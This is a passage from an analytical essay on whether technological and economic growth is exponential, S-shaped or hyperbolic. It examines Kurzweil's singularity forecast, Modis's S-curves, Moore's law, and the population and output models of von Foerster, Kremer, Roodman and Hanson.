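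Existing knowledge both helps and hinders researchers, and the exponent 1 − β gives the net effect. If β is between 0 and 1, each year's absolute gain grows as technology advances, but the percentage gain falls. If β is above 1, the absolute gain shrinks too. Steady exponential growth from a fixed number of researchers requires β to be exactly 0.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to L^λ/A^β. If L stops growing, the numerator stays constant while the denominator keeps rising, so growth slows. Suppose that λ is 1, β is 2.5, and technology is growing at 2 percent a year when the number of researchers levels off. Growth falls to 1 percent after 20 years and 0.5 percent after 60. Technology roughly doubles in a century, whereas steady 2 percent growth would have multiplied it by more than seven. In this model, technology keeps improving without ever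 reaching a ceiling, but its growth is no longer exponential.

Keeping growth at 2 percent would take 5 percent more researchers every year, or a doubling about every 14 years. With λ at 0.5, it would take 10 percent more every year. Jones suggested that technology itself had made the increase in researchers possible by allowing the population to grow exponentially, so there were more people to have ideas.

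In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues put β at about 0.2 for chip density, 2.5 for the whole economy and between 3.7 and 6.4 for corn. With λ set to 1, each doubling of chip density raises the effort needed for the next by about 15 percent, while each doubling of the economy's productivity raises it nearly sixfold. Total effort on chips rose 18-fold because density doubled more than twenty times. Chips are among the fields where the difficulty of improvement has grown most slowly, so Kurzweil chose the most favourable major example he could have found.

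Even there, the extra researchers mattered. Chip density would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014, instead of three millionfold, if effort had stayed at its 1971 level, according to Jones's equation with β at 0.2. This is a calculation from a simple model, not a measurement, but it gives an idea of how much of the increase may be due to rising effort.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a related argument in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They called the tendency of science to get harder as it advances the "complexity brake", and their example was the brain. In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation between neurons they find, so understanding it was "getting harder as we learn more".

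Allen and Greaves used the brake to dispute Kurzweil's date of 2045. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs the argument, human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, finding a way to duplicate brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of brain science, which had barely begun to describe its subject. Allen and Greaves expected a singularity to be "a very long time coming", as quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, but they did not call it impossible.

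In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the 2005 book whose title he had parodied. Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than its wiring looks. He estimated that the human genome, which guides the brain's growth, holds only about 50 million bytes of information once compressed. That is far too little to specify trillions of connections one by one, so the brain must build most of them by repeating a limited number of patterns.

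This is a good reply to the idea that researchers must describe every neuron separately, but it does not show that the patterns are easy to discover. A short computer program can produce behaviour that takes years to understand, and the genome also relies on the chemistry of cells and on a child's experiences after birth. The size of the genome limits how much design information there is to find, but we can infer little from it about how many researchers it will take to find it.

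In terms of Jones's equation, Allen and Greaves thought β was large in brain science, and Kurzweil thought better scanners and computers would more than make up for it. Neither side offered a measurement. The estimates by Bloom and colleagues support the idea of a brake, since research productivity fell in nearly every field they examined, but they also show that its strength varies greatly. Progress can still be exponential for decades if enough researchers are added to offset the fall in productivity.

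The argument also depended on AI needing detailed knowledge of the brain. Kurzweil credited recent AI to neural networks, which borrow only loosely from biology and so belong mostly to the third route, building something from scratch. A brake on brain science does little to slow that route, though it may face obstacles of its own.

### What this implies for machine researchers

Extrapolating exponential growth also requires forecasting its inputs. For chip density to keep doubling every two years from 2014 to 2045, research effort would have to grow about eightfold, if the past relation between effort and density held. That is expensive but conceivable. Kurzweil's date of 2045 requires much more, because his derivation needs about 30 doublings of computing per dollar in the preceding fifteen years. If computing per dollar behaves like chip density, research effort would have to grow about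 64-fold in that time. It seems unlikely that the number of human researchers could grow so quickly.

The record of rising research inputs comes from a period when people did nearly all the research, and the supply of researchers depended on births, education and budgets. If AI systems can do research, the supply of researchers could grow as fast as people can build and improve computers. The decline in research productivity therefore does not rule out faster growth, or even an intelligence explosion.

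A large supply of machine researchers would not be enough by itself either. Suppose that λ is 1 and the effective number of researchers rises tenfold once, then stays fixed. The growth rate also jumps tenfold, but it declines as the easier ideas run out. By the time it returns to its original level, technology has improved by a factor of only about 2.5 if β is 2.5, the figure for the whole economy, but by a factor of 100,000 if β is 0.2, the figure for chips. The same tenfold increase could bring a modest gain or a transformation, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find in the fields where the machines work.

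## Do growth curves of this kind flatten?

Growth in a single technology nearly always flattens eventually, because it uses up something it depends on. Predicting when it will flatten is much harder. Early data from an S-curve contain little information about how high the curve will go, and forecasters who tried to estimate the ceiling from such data have often put it far too low.

### What slows the growth

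The logistic equation can also be written, as Ord does, as exponential growth with a small braking term subtracted:

A′ = kA − kA²/K.

K is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate when A is tiny. As A rises, the growth rate falls below k by a share equal to A/K, the fraction of the ceiling already reached. A quantity that starts out growing at 10 percent a year grows at 9.9 percent when it reaches a hundredth of its ceiling, 9 percent at a tenth and 5 percent at half.

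The brake stands for whatever is running out. For rabbits in a fenced field, it is grass; for an epidemic, people who have not yet caught the disease; and for a new product, people who have not yet bought it. In each case, growth depends on both the current total and how much room is left to grow.

The logistic equation also assumes that the brake tightens in exact proportion to A, but a real brake need not work this way. For example, rabbits may breed at full speed until the grass is nearly gone, and then starve.

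### Why early data leave the ceiling open

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show how much depends on that assumption. They consider growth that starts to slow only when the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Four such curves, with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, are identical until they reach 0.25, so even with perfect measurements up to that height, no one could tell them apart.

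If growth really is logistic, three exact measurements are enough to determine the curve, but small errors in them can change the result greatly. Early data give a good estimate of the growth rate but a poor one of the ceiling, because the slowdown is still too small to distinguish from noise. Data from after the midpoint give a better estimate of the ceiling than of the growth rate.

Sandberg and colleagues tested whether early data can reveal the ceiling of a logistic curve. They set the true ceiling at 1 and estimated it from five noisy readings, the last taken when the curve had reached about 27 percent of its ceiling. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. Both averages were close to the true value, but individual estimates were much less certain. The method also considered only ceilings between 0 and 2, so it could not have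 overestimated the ceiling tenfold.

Forecasters working on real data have made mistakes of that size. A peer-reviewed paper published in July 2020 used a logistic model to predict that Covid-19 would infect 14.12 million people worldwide in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases. This was partly because the model could not represent later waves of infection, but a forecaster who extrapolates a technology faces the same problem when somebody finds a new way to do the job.

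The errors also tend to be underestimates. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of the ceiling drift towards twice the current level, which puts the curve's midpoint at about the present day. They suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that whatever limits growth takes effect early.

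Oil forecasts show both the appeal of the method and its weakness. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert correctly predicted that American production would peak around 1970, but he also predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and it did not. American production passed its 1970 level in 2018, after drillers learned to extract oil from shale.

Theodore Modis, the physicist who argues that there are only S-curves, has used them to make some successful forecasts. From data up to 1988, he estimated that AIDS would level off at 2.3 percent of American deaths, and the figures for the following years matched his estimate. The epidemic was probably near its midpoint by 1988, and fitted S-curves become reliable around that stage. His forecast for the internet was less accurate. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he expected the share of people online outside the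 United States and the European Union to level off at 33 percent within ten years, though he allowed for another wave of growth later. By 2023, about two thirds of the world's population was online.

Modis also tries to set an upper limit on how much further any exponential trend can grow. When an S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, it differs from the matching exponential curve by 15 percent, and the ceiling is about seven times the current level. He adds that a process cannot seriously affect society until it has completed about a tenth of its growth. From this and three examples, he concludes that at most a 14-fold rise remains after Kurzweil's "knee".

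The arithmetic is correct, but it gives only a minimum for the ceiling. If accurate data show no bend, the ceiling must be at least several times higher than the present level, and it could be a million times higher. The maximum comes entirely from the claim about serious effects on society. The history of computers contradicts that claim, since they had transformed banking, science and war long before chips reached a tenth of their present power.

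### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's most disputed evidence against a ceiling is a chart of major events, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one, both on logarithmic scales. In one version, multicellular life appears a billion years ago, and the Cambrian burst of new animal forms follows 570 million years later. The Industrial Revolution appears 225 years ago, and modern physics follows 125 years later. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as evidence that evolution and technology form one accelerating process.

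Much of the data came from Modis, who draws the opposite conclusion. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he collected 302 dates from thirteen lists, including Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, and grouped them into 28 "canonical" milestones.

The obvious objection is to how the milestones were selected. Only Boyer and Modis set out to list the 25 most important events; the other compilers were writing timelines for other purposes. Sagan's was the only outside list to cover the twentieth century, but its dates there were too coarse to be of much use, so the recent milestones come largely from Modis himself. He later acknowledged as further weaknesses that he had added the dates to Boyer's list, which had none, and that another list was a biology professor's class assignment.

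The way Modis grouped the dates may matter even more. He sorted them into time intervals that get steadily longer towards the past, and chose the intervals so that each contained one cluster. Milestones picked this way will tend to be further apart the older they are, which is the pattern the chart is supposed to show. Modis says the clusters were visible before he chose the intervals, but no outside test confirms this.

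Recency is a separate problem, because people remember the recent past in more detail and so list more events from it. Suppose a historian recalls one event from 10 years ago, one from 20, one from 40, one from 80 and so on. The gap after each event is half its age, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. A historian in 1900 with the same kind of memory would have drawn the same line, leading to 1900. Modis raises this possibility himself. When an acquaintance told him he should have included Facebook, which she thought as important as the internet, he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years.

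Korotayev (2018) answers part of the objection about selection in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. He compared Modis's milestones with a list of twenty "biospheric revolutions" by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who used none of the same sources and often chose different events. Both lists fit almost the same curve. But Panov's sources could share the bias towards recent events. In a later chapter, Korotayev accepts that biased perception can produce a curve of this shape, but argues that the acceleration is mainly real.

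Some of the acceleration is surely real, since far more changed between 1800 and 2000 than in any two centuries of the Stone Age. It is unclear whether a list of memorable events can measure the acceleration well enough to predict when it will end.

### Three readings of the same events

Korotayev finds that the events on Kurzweil's chart follow a hyperbola, not an exponential as Kurzweil claimed. The number of milestones per year is about 2.05/(2029 − t), where t is the calendar year. The formula gives roughly one milestone a century in 1829, and the rate becomes infinite in 2029, or in 2027 for Panov's list.

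The fit is extremely close, but it supports the date less than it seems. Moving the singularity by 29 years changes the time between it and the first stars, 10 billion years ago, by three parts in a billion, so the older events have almost no influence on the date. The date comes from the last few milestones, where the choice of events is most open to dispute.

Korotayev thinks the date probably marks a turning point, after which the pace of change will slow for a long time, rather than the start of infinite progress. His precedent is world population, which followed a similar hyperbola until about 1970 and then departed from it. The curve cannot show what happens after it breaks down, so his conclusion depends on how good the precedent is.

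Modis reaches a similar view by fitting an S-curve. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumes that all his milestones are equally important. The complexity each one adds is then inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. "Complexity" therefore measures only how quickly milestones arrive, and nobody can calculate the latest milestone's contribution until the next one appears.

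He then compared two curves, plotted against milestone number instead of time. In one, the complexity added per milestone rises exponentially. In the other, it follows the bell-shaped slope of a logistic curve, peaking around 1990 and then falling. The fits gave a confidence level of 70 percent for the logistic and 30 percent for the exponential, so the data ruled out neither. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise argues that the events can be either the first half of a logistic curve or a sequence that ends in a singularity.

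The two curves predict very different dates for the next milestones. Modis published one set of dates in 2002. In 2012 he moved them about five years earlier, apparently because he counted from the internet milestone of 1995 instead of from 2000.

| Modis's curve | Next milestones, 2002 version | Next milestones, 2012 version |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2038, 2083, 2152 | 2033, 2078, 2146 |
| Exponential | 2013, 2020, 2023 | 2009, 2015, 2018 |

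Modis later updated *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* with twenty more years of data and reported that none of the milestones forecast from the exponential curve had appeared. He still expected the next milestone in about 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

He soon changed his mind. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted AI as a milestone that had already arrived and expected the next one between 2050 and 2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates the AI milestone to 2023. That is ten years earlier than his logistic curve had predicted and about fourteen years later than the exponential had, so the logistic forecast was only slightly closer.

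The new list of 14 milestones, which starts with the control of fire, does not yet show the slowdown Modis forecasts either. By his own dates, 46 years passed between modern physics and the cluster of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, another 46 before the internet, and then only 28 before AI.

The result also depends on the date chosen for AI. If it were 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, the gap after the internet would be 17 years, almost exactly what Korotayev's hyperbola implies. But the hyperbola would also require equally important milestones in about 2020 and 2024, and soon afterwards one every few months.

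Even a clear failure of Modis's exponential curve would only slightly weaken Kurzweil's forecasts. The curve is exponential in the number of milestones, not in time. Each gap between milestones is a little less than half as long as the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite total and the curve reaches infinity in the early 2020s. Its failure would be evidence against a finite-time singularity at that date, which Kurzweil never predicted. It would be little evidence about whether computing will keep improving by a steady percentage.

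### Does a new S-curve follow each old one?

Kurzweil responds to arguments from S-curves by claiming that a new paradigm takes over from each exhausted one. Overall growth stays exponential only if each new paradigm arrives in time and has a proportionately higher ceiling than the last.

Suppose every technology in a series improves performance tenfold and then stalls. If a new one takes over every 10 years, performance rises ten-millionfold in 70 years. If the technologies instead last 10, 20 and then 40 years, only three fit into the same period, and performance rises a thousandfold. If a new one takes over every 10 years but each adds the same amount, so that the ceilings are 10, 20 and 30 instead of 10, 100 and 1,000, growth is linear.

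Long-distance communication has long met both conditions. The first transatlantic telephone cable, laid in 1956, carried 36 calls at once, and by 1976 a copper cable could carry about 4,000. Optical fibre replaced copper on the route in 1988, and the first fibre cable carried about 40,000. Capacity had doubled roughly every three years with copper, and it took only slightly longer to double during the switch to fibre. In the longer records that Nagy and colleagues used, some of which go back to the nineteenth century, bandwidth grew faster than exponentially as new technologies replaced old ones.

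Aircraft speed kept rising when jets replaced propellers, but it flattened when no faster technology replaced jets. Propeller aircraft approached their limit at around 470 miles an hour in 1939, and jets soon passed it. In 1976 an American SR-71 spy plane set a record of about 2,190 miles an hour, which no crewed jet has officially beaten. Rockets could have replaced jets, and a rocket plane had already flown twice as fast in 1967, but few people had a use for that speed at that price. Airliners today fly no faster than those of the early 1960s. Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, left service in 2003 without a replacement.

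Fuel, noise and a lack of paying customers contributed much to this limit, along with the physics of flight. A successor technology can therefore exist without replacing the one before it.

Modis objects more generally to Kurzweil's reply, arguing that a series of S-curves usually forms one larger S-curve, which also saturates. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries, and the growth of the Italian railways, which came in three waves. Near the top of the larger curve, each new wave is smaller and shorter than the last. Modis therefore treats shortening product cycles as a sign that a technology is nearing exhaustion. In his example, a worker who sees the names on computer boxes change three times as often as before could conclude that the technology is 87 percent exhausted.

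Kurzweil would read the same boxes as a sign of acceleration. The size of the steps could settle the disagreement, since the steps should get smaller if Modis is right and stay proportionately as large if Kurzweil is. The length of the cycles cannot settle it, because both men expect the cycles to get shorter.

### The record in computing

One source of improvement in computer chips has clearly ended. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why shrinking a transistor brought several benefits at once. If engineers cut its dimensions and voltage by 30 percent, it takes up half the area, switches about 40 percent faster and uses half the power. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors without giving off more heat.

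This "Dennard scaling" broke down in about 2005. At very low voltages transistors leak current even when they are switched off, so engineers could no longer keep cutting the voltage. Without that cut, the same shrinkage and gain in speed would double the heat from each chip, so clock speeds stalled and chip makers began putting several processors on each chip. Extra processors only help with work that programmers can divide into parts and run at the same time. Neural network training divides very well, so the change has limited AI less than most software.

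Moore's law has slowed but not stopped. Gordon Moore estimated in 1965 that the number of components on a chip doubled every year, and changed this to every two years in 1975. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said that the company's pace was closer to every two and a half years. Cost is a growing obstacle. Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of a chip factory doubles every three years, or rises about tenfold in a decade, so chipmakers could run out of money before they reach physical limits.

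An S-curve fit would still have misled anyone who relied on it. In 2012 Modis expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise at most eightfold further and reach a ceiling by the late 2020s. Poulson, the Intel chip he used to support this forecast, had 3.1 billion transistors. Ten years later Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI, had 80 billion, about 26 times as many. The H100 is a different sort of chip and a larger one, but its size accounts for only a small part of the difference.

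For forecasts of AI, the price of computing matters more than the number of transistors. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the cost of AI hardware was falling by 30 percent a year for the same performance, which halves it in about 1.9 years. The research group Epoch AI has described the trend as 30 percent more performance per dollar each year, which doubles it in 2.6 years. Designers have also improved performance by storing numbers in fewer bits, going from 32 to 16, 8 and sometimes 4, which leaves little room for further gains of this kind.

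Both estimated doubling times are longer than the sixteen to twenty months that Kurzweil's figures imply, though the comparison is rough because the measures differ. His date of 2045 requires about 30 doublings after the early 2030s, which would take between 58 and 79 years at 1.9 to 2.6 years each.

The three-dimensional circuit, which Kurzweil expected to come next, has arrived only in part. Manufacturers stack memory chips in layers and place them beside the processor, but processors still do most of their work in a single layer of transistors. Computing has therefore kept growing exponentially since Dennard scaling ended, though apparently more slowly than before. This growth exceeds what Modis expected but falls short of what Kurzweil's forecast requires.

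### Has innovation already peaked?

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, claimed in 2005 that innovation had been slowing for more than a century. He counted more than 7,000 events from a published history of science and technology by date and divided the counts by world population. The rate per person peaked in 1873, and his other measure, American patents per head, peaked in 1915. He fitted a curve to the innovations and projected that by 2024 the rate would fall to its level in the Dark Ages.

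John Smart, a futurist who expects continued acceleration, replied that people overlook much of modern innovation because it takes place inside machines. A new search algorithm may change more lives than a new kind of plough, but it is less likely to appear in a history book. Kurzweil objected that the choice of events was arbitrary, and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler suggested tracking capabilities instead, such as the speed of transport and the cost of computing. Capabilities are easier to measure, but as aircraft show, not all of them support the case for acceleration.

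Dividing by population can also hide growth in the total number of innovations. The world's population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so the rate per person could fall by three quarters while the number of innovations each year still rose. A falling rate per person fits the evidence that research takes growing effort, but it does not show that progress as a whole has slowed.

Huebner and Kurzweil both used lists of events but came to opposite conclusions. Kurzweil's lists contain a few dozen events over billions of years, and the events get closer together towards the present. Huebner's list contains thousands over a few centuries, and it may omit recent events that historians have not yet recognised as important. Such lists seem too sensitive to the compiler's choices to show whether progress is speeding up.

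### How high is the ceiling?

Physics limits the growth of anything that needs matter or energy, even for a civilisation that spreads through space. Sandberg notes that the volume such a civilisation can reach grows no faster than a sphere expanding at the speed of light, which means no faster than the cube of time. A sphere with a radius of 100 light-years needs at least 26 years to double its volume, and one of 1,000 light-years needs at least 260. Because the doubling time keeps lengthening, exponential growth cannot continue. Sandberg thinks a limit on knowledge or culture is less obvious, although physics also restricts how much information a given region can store.

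Kurzweil accepts that such limits exist. He estimates that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform 10⁴² calculations per second. An H100, which weighs roughly a kilogram with its circuit board, performs about 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. Closing the gap would take about 90 doublings, or about 170 years at one every 1.9 years, so this limit would not affect a forecast for 2045.

Heat, manufacturing cost or lack of demand could stop the growth much sooner. Modis thinks lack of demand will stop it, just as buyers stopped asking for thinner pocket calculators, though there is no sign of this so far in the market for AI chips. He expects the largest computers to fall short of Kurzweil's most ambitious figure, 10⁵⁰ operations per second, by a factor of at least 10²⁵.

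A ceiling is therefore almost certain, and the dispute is over how high it is. Even if Modis's objection is right, dividing 10⁵⁰ by 10²⁵ still leaves an upper limit of 10²⁵ operations per second, which equals a billion human brains by Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ for one brain.

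## Has the world economy grown faster than exponentially?

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. It forecast population quite well for more than thirty years before it failed badly. World output seems to have accelerated in a similar way, at least from about 1700 to the middle of the twentieth century. Researchers disagree about whether that acceleration was one long process or a few separate jumps.

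### The doomsday equation

Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers follow an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different, because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might protect itself better against nature, and its growth rate would then rise with its size. The best fit to their data was

N = 179 billion / T⁰·⁹⁹,

where N is the number of people and T is the number of years left until 2026.87, which falls in the middle of November.

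The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the years remaining. This corresponds to an r of about 2 in the growth equation A′ = kAʳ.

The exact day was probably a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the margin of error was five and a half years either way. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he did not really believe that the population would become infinite. He and his colleagues warned that if it kept growing, their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They wanted families to have little more than two children each, to hold the population steady.

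The table compares their formula with the World Bank's population figures, taken from FRED's *Population, Total for World*. Both columns give mid-year values.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For three decades the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1962 the demographer Harold Dorn wrote that the forecast would set a record for "the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", a remark quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). He was wrong, and a 1987 follow-up in *Science*, which Umpleby lists on his website, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

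Accounts differ on when the forecast failed. The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), puts it at around 1993, whereas Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Doch kein Weltuntergang am 13. November 2026* puts it at 1975. Both dates are right, because the growth rate fell below the forecast before the total population did. The formula implies a growth rate of about 0.99/T, or 1.9 percent a year in 1975, and actual growth fell below that rate at about that time. But the population was then 12 percent above the curve, so the curve took almost two more decades to catch up.

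The growth rate had peaked much earlier. Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023) puts the peak at 2.2 percent a year in 1962 and 1963, and reports that the rate has halved since then. The formula required growth of nearly 3.8 percent in 2000, but the actual rate was about 1.4 percent.

### Why the forecast failed

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster described population growth correctly just as the pattern was ending. Growth slowed because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

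Dean Spears, an economic demographer, argues in the same article that von Foerster misunderstood what caused population growth. Better food, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive, while families had not started having many more of them. This can raise the growth rate only once, since child deaths cannot fall below zero, and parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. Contraception, women's education and the move to cities lowered birth rates further.

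Demographers had also pointed out in the 1960s that a population cannot double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. Ord's theorem about generation times implies that this limit rules out an infinite population, but the limit does not explain why growth slowed as early as the 1960s, when the doubling time was still more than thirty years.

Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) describes a "Doomsday Conference" that researchers held in Vienna when the day came. The economist Javier Birchenall had published an essay on the forecast in *Science* a few weeks earlier. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes him saying that hyperbolic growth "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s. He thinks the mathematics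 was sound but von Foerster mistook a temporary pattern for a universal law.

Birchenall illustrated the mistake with a forecast of his own, in which the world's population shrinks by 0.77 percent a year, as Japan's does now, and reaches zero on 5 May 3108. A steady decline at that rate would leave nearly two million people alive on that date, but this doesn't undermine his point. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, he applies the same warning to forecasts about technology and artificial intelligence, where current progress may be real and important without accelerating forever.

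The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, quoted in the same article, never expected the curve to work as a forecast, because biology limits how many children a woman can have. But he thinks its good fit to past data may reflect real feedback, in which more people produce more knowledge, and better technology lets still more people survive.

### How more people could speed up growth

The economist Michael Kremer built this feedback into a model. In Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, it works in three steps:

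1. More people produce more ideas. Once somebody has invented a better plough, everyone can copy it, so an idea is worth more in a larger population but costs no more to discover. Kremer assumes that the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people.
2. Ideas raise output, because farmers with better methods get more food from the same land.
3. Output supports more people. While most people live near subsistence, extra food lets more children survive, and the population grows until income per person is back where it started.

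The third step follows Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population grows until it runs short of food. Because the supply of land is fixed, each additional worker adds less output than the one before. Suppose output per person is A/P^(1/3), where A is technology and P is population. If population always adjusts to keep output per person constant, P is proportional to A³, so doubling technology eventually supports eight times as many people.

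Population then grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms. Since technology grows at a rate proportional to P, population does too:

P′/P = cP, or P′ = cP²,

where c is a constant. This is hyperbolic growth with r = 2, the same curve that von Foerster and his colleagues found.

The feedback can continue even if ideas become much harder to find. In Jones's equation, with λ set to 1, the growth rate of technology is proportional to P/A^β, where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If P is proportional to A³, the growth rate is proportional to A^(3 − β), so it keeps rising as long as β is below 3. The estimate of 2.5 for the modern American economy would be low enough, though it may not apply to ancient farmers.

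Kremer also tested the idea on societies that had no contact with one another. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with the most people should have advanced fastest. By 1500 they had. Eurasia and Africa were the most advanced, followed by the Americas and then Australia and Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

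This is better evidence than a curve fitted to world totals, because it compares separate societies over the same period. But there are only five societies, and the larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. Those species could have raised both population and technology even if the number of inventors had no effect.

The feedback broke at the third step. Births could keep up with technology while it improved by a small fraction of a percent a year, but not once it improved by 1 or 2 percent a year, so income per person began to rise. Kremer assumed that rising income speeds up population growth among poor people and slows it among rich ones. Once people are rich enough, more output makes them richer without adding many more of them, and the number of potential inventors stops accelerating.

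Kremer's model can therefore produce both the long acceleration and the slowdown after it. But he published it three decades after population growth had peaked, so he was explaining a slowdown that had already begun. Income may also be only part of the cause of the slowdown, since birth rates have fallen in many countries that are still poor.

### One accelerating process

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an article for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) applied a related idea to total world output. In his model, a larger economy has more capacity to innovate, so its growth rate tends to rise as it grows. He fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019.

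*Modeling the Human Trajectory* adds randomness to the growth model. Historical growth is irregular because of plagues, wars and lucky discoveries, and in a feedback process their effects last. A century of bad luck leaves the economy smaller, so it grows more slowly in the next. The model therefore gives a range of possible dates for the economy to become infinite instead of a single one. The median date is 2047, so half of the simulated futures reach infinity by then.

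Roodman calls an infinite economy impossible and reads the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and could end in an explosion, a collapse or a mixture of the two. The date also depends on a growth rate that the world has not reached. In his main fit, the growth rate is proportional to output to the power 0.55, so doubling output raises the growth rate by 46 percent. Ignoring randomness, output becomes infinite in 1/(0.55g) years, where g is the current growth rate.

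The fitted curve implies growth of about 7 percent a year in 2020 and infinite output in 2046. World output was actually growing at about 3 percent a year before the pandemic. Starting from that rate in 2020, the same equation reaches infinity in about 2081. In the model, the difference between 7 and 3 percent is due to chance. But growth has stayed below the curve for decades, so it seems more likely that the feedback has weakened.

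In 2001, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette had reached a similar date in a paper that Nagy and colleagues cite as an example of hyperbolic growth. They fitted curves to both population and economic output and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. Like Nagy and colleagues, they expected growth to change regime instead of becoming infinite, and they thought the peak in population growth around 1970 showed that the change had already begun.

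Both dates fall more than twenty years after von Foerster's. He and his colleagues used data only up to 1958, when population growth was still speeding up. A hyperbola fitted to data that include the slowdown will tend to reach infinity later. As long as growth doesn't accelerate, refitting the curve to newer data will keep pushing the date further into the future.

### A series of growth modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a similar record with three eras of steady growth, which he calls the foraging, farming and industry growth modes. The economy doubles at a roughly constant pace within a mode, then switches to a much faster one.

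| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the last mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times |

The last row assumes that the next speed-up will be about as large as one of the previous two. Hanson thought this faster growth mode might appear within the next century, because each earlier mode had ended after the economy had grown a few hundredfold. He called the evidence weak. It consists of only two transitions, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

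Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years implies growth of more than 11 percent a year, which some countries have managed for a while but the world never has. In Hanson's model, the economy approaches this rate as industry takes over from farming. At the actual rate of about 3 percent, world output doubles every 23 years. A speed-up of 144 to 246 times from that rate would give a doubling time of about five to eight weeks.

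Roodman and Hanson agree that growth has sped up enormously since the Stone Age and could do so again. In Roodman's model, the growth rate should keep rising as the economy gets bigger, so seventy years without acceleration are evidence against it. But Hanson's model allows long periods of steady growth, so those years are little evidence for or against it. They don't help predict when the next jump will come, and they are equally compatible with no further jump.

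Hanson's approach is also more flexible. Each extra mode adds a growth rate and a starting date that he can adjust to match the data, so a good fit is less surprising. A single hyperbola describes thousands of years with only a few numbers, which would be a strong point in its favour if the figures for those years were reliable.

### How good are the old figures?

Nobody measured the world economy before modern times, or counted the world's people for most of the past. Kremer's population figures begin with estimates by the ecologist Edward Deevey for one million, 300,000 and 25,000 BC. From 10,000 BC onwards, they come largely from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Hanson replaced Deevey's estimates with more recent ones, remarking that Deevey's never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and that Deevey cited no other sources for them.

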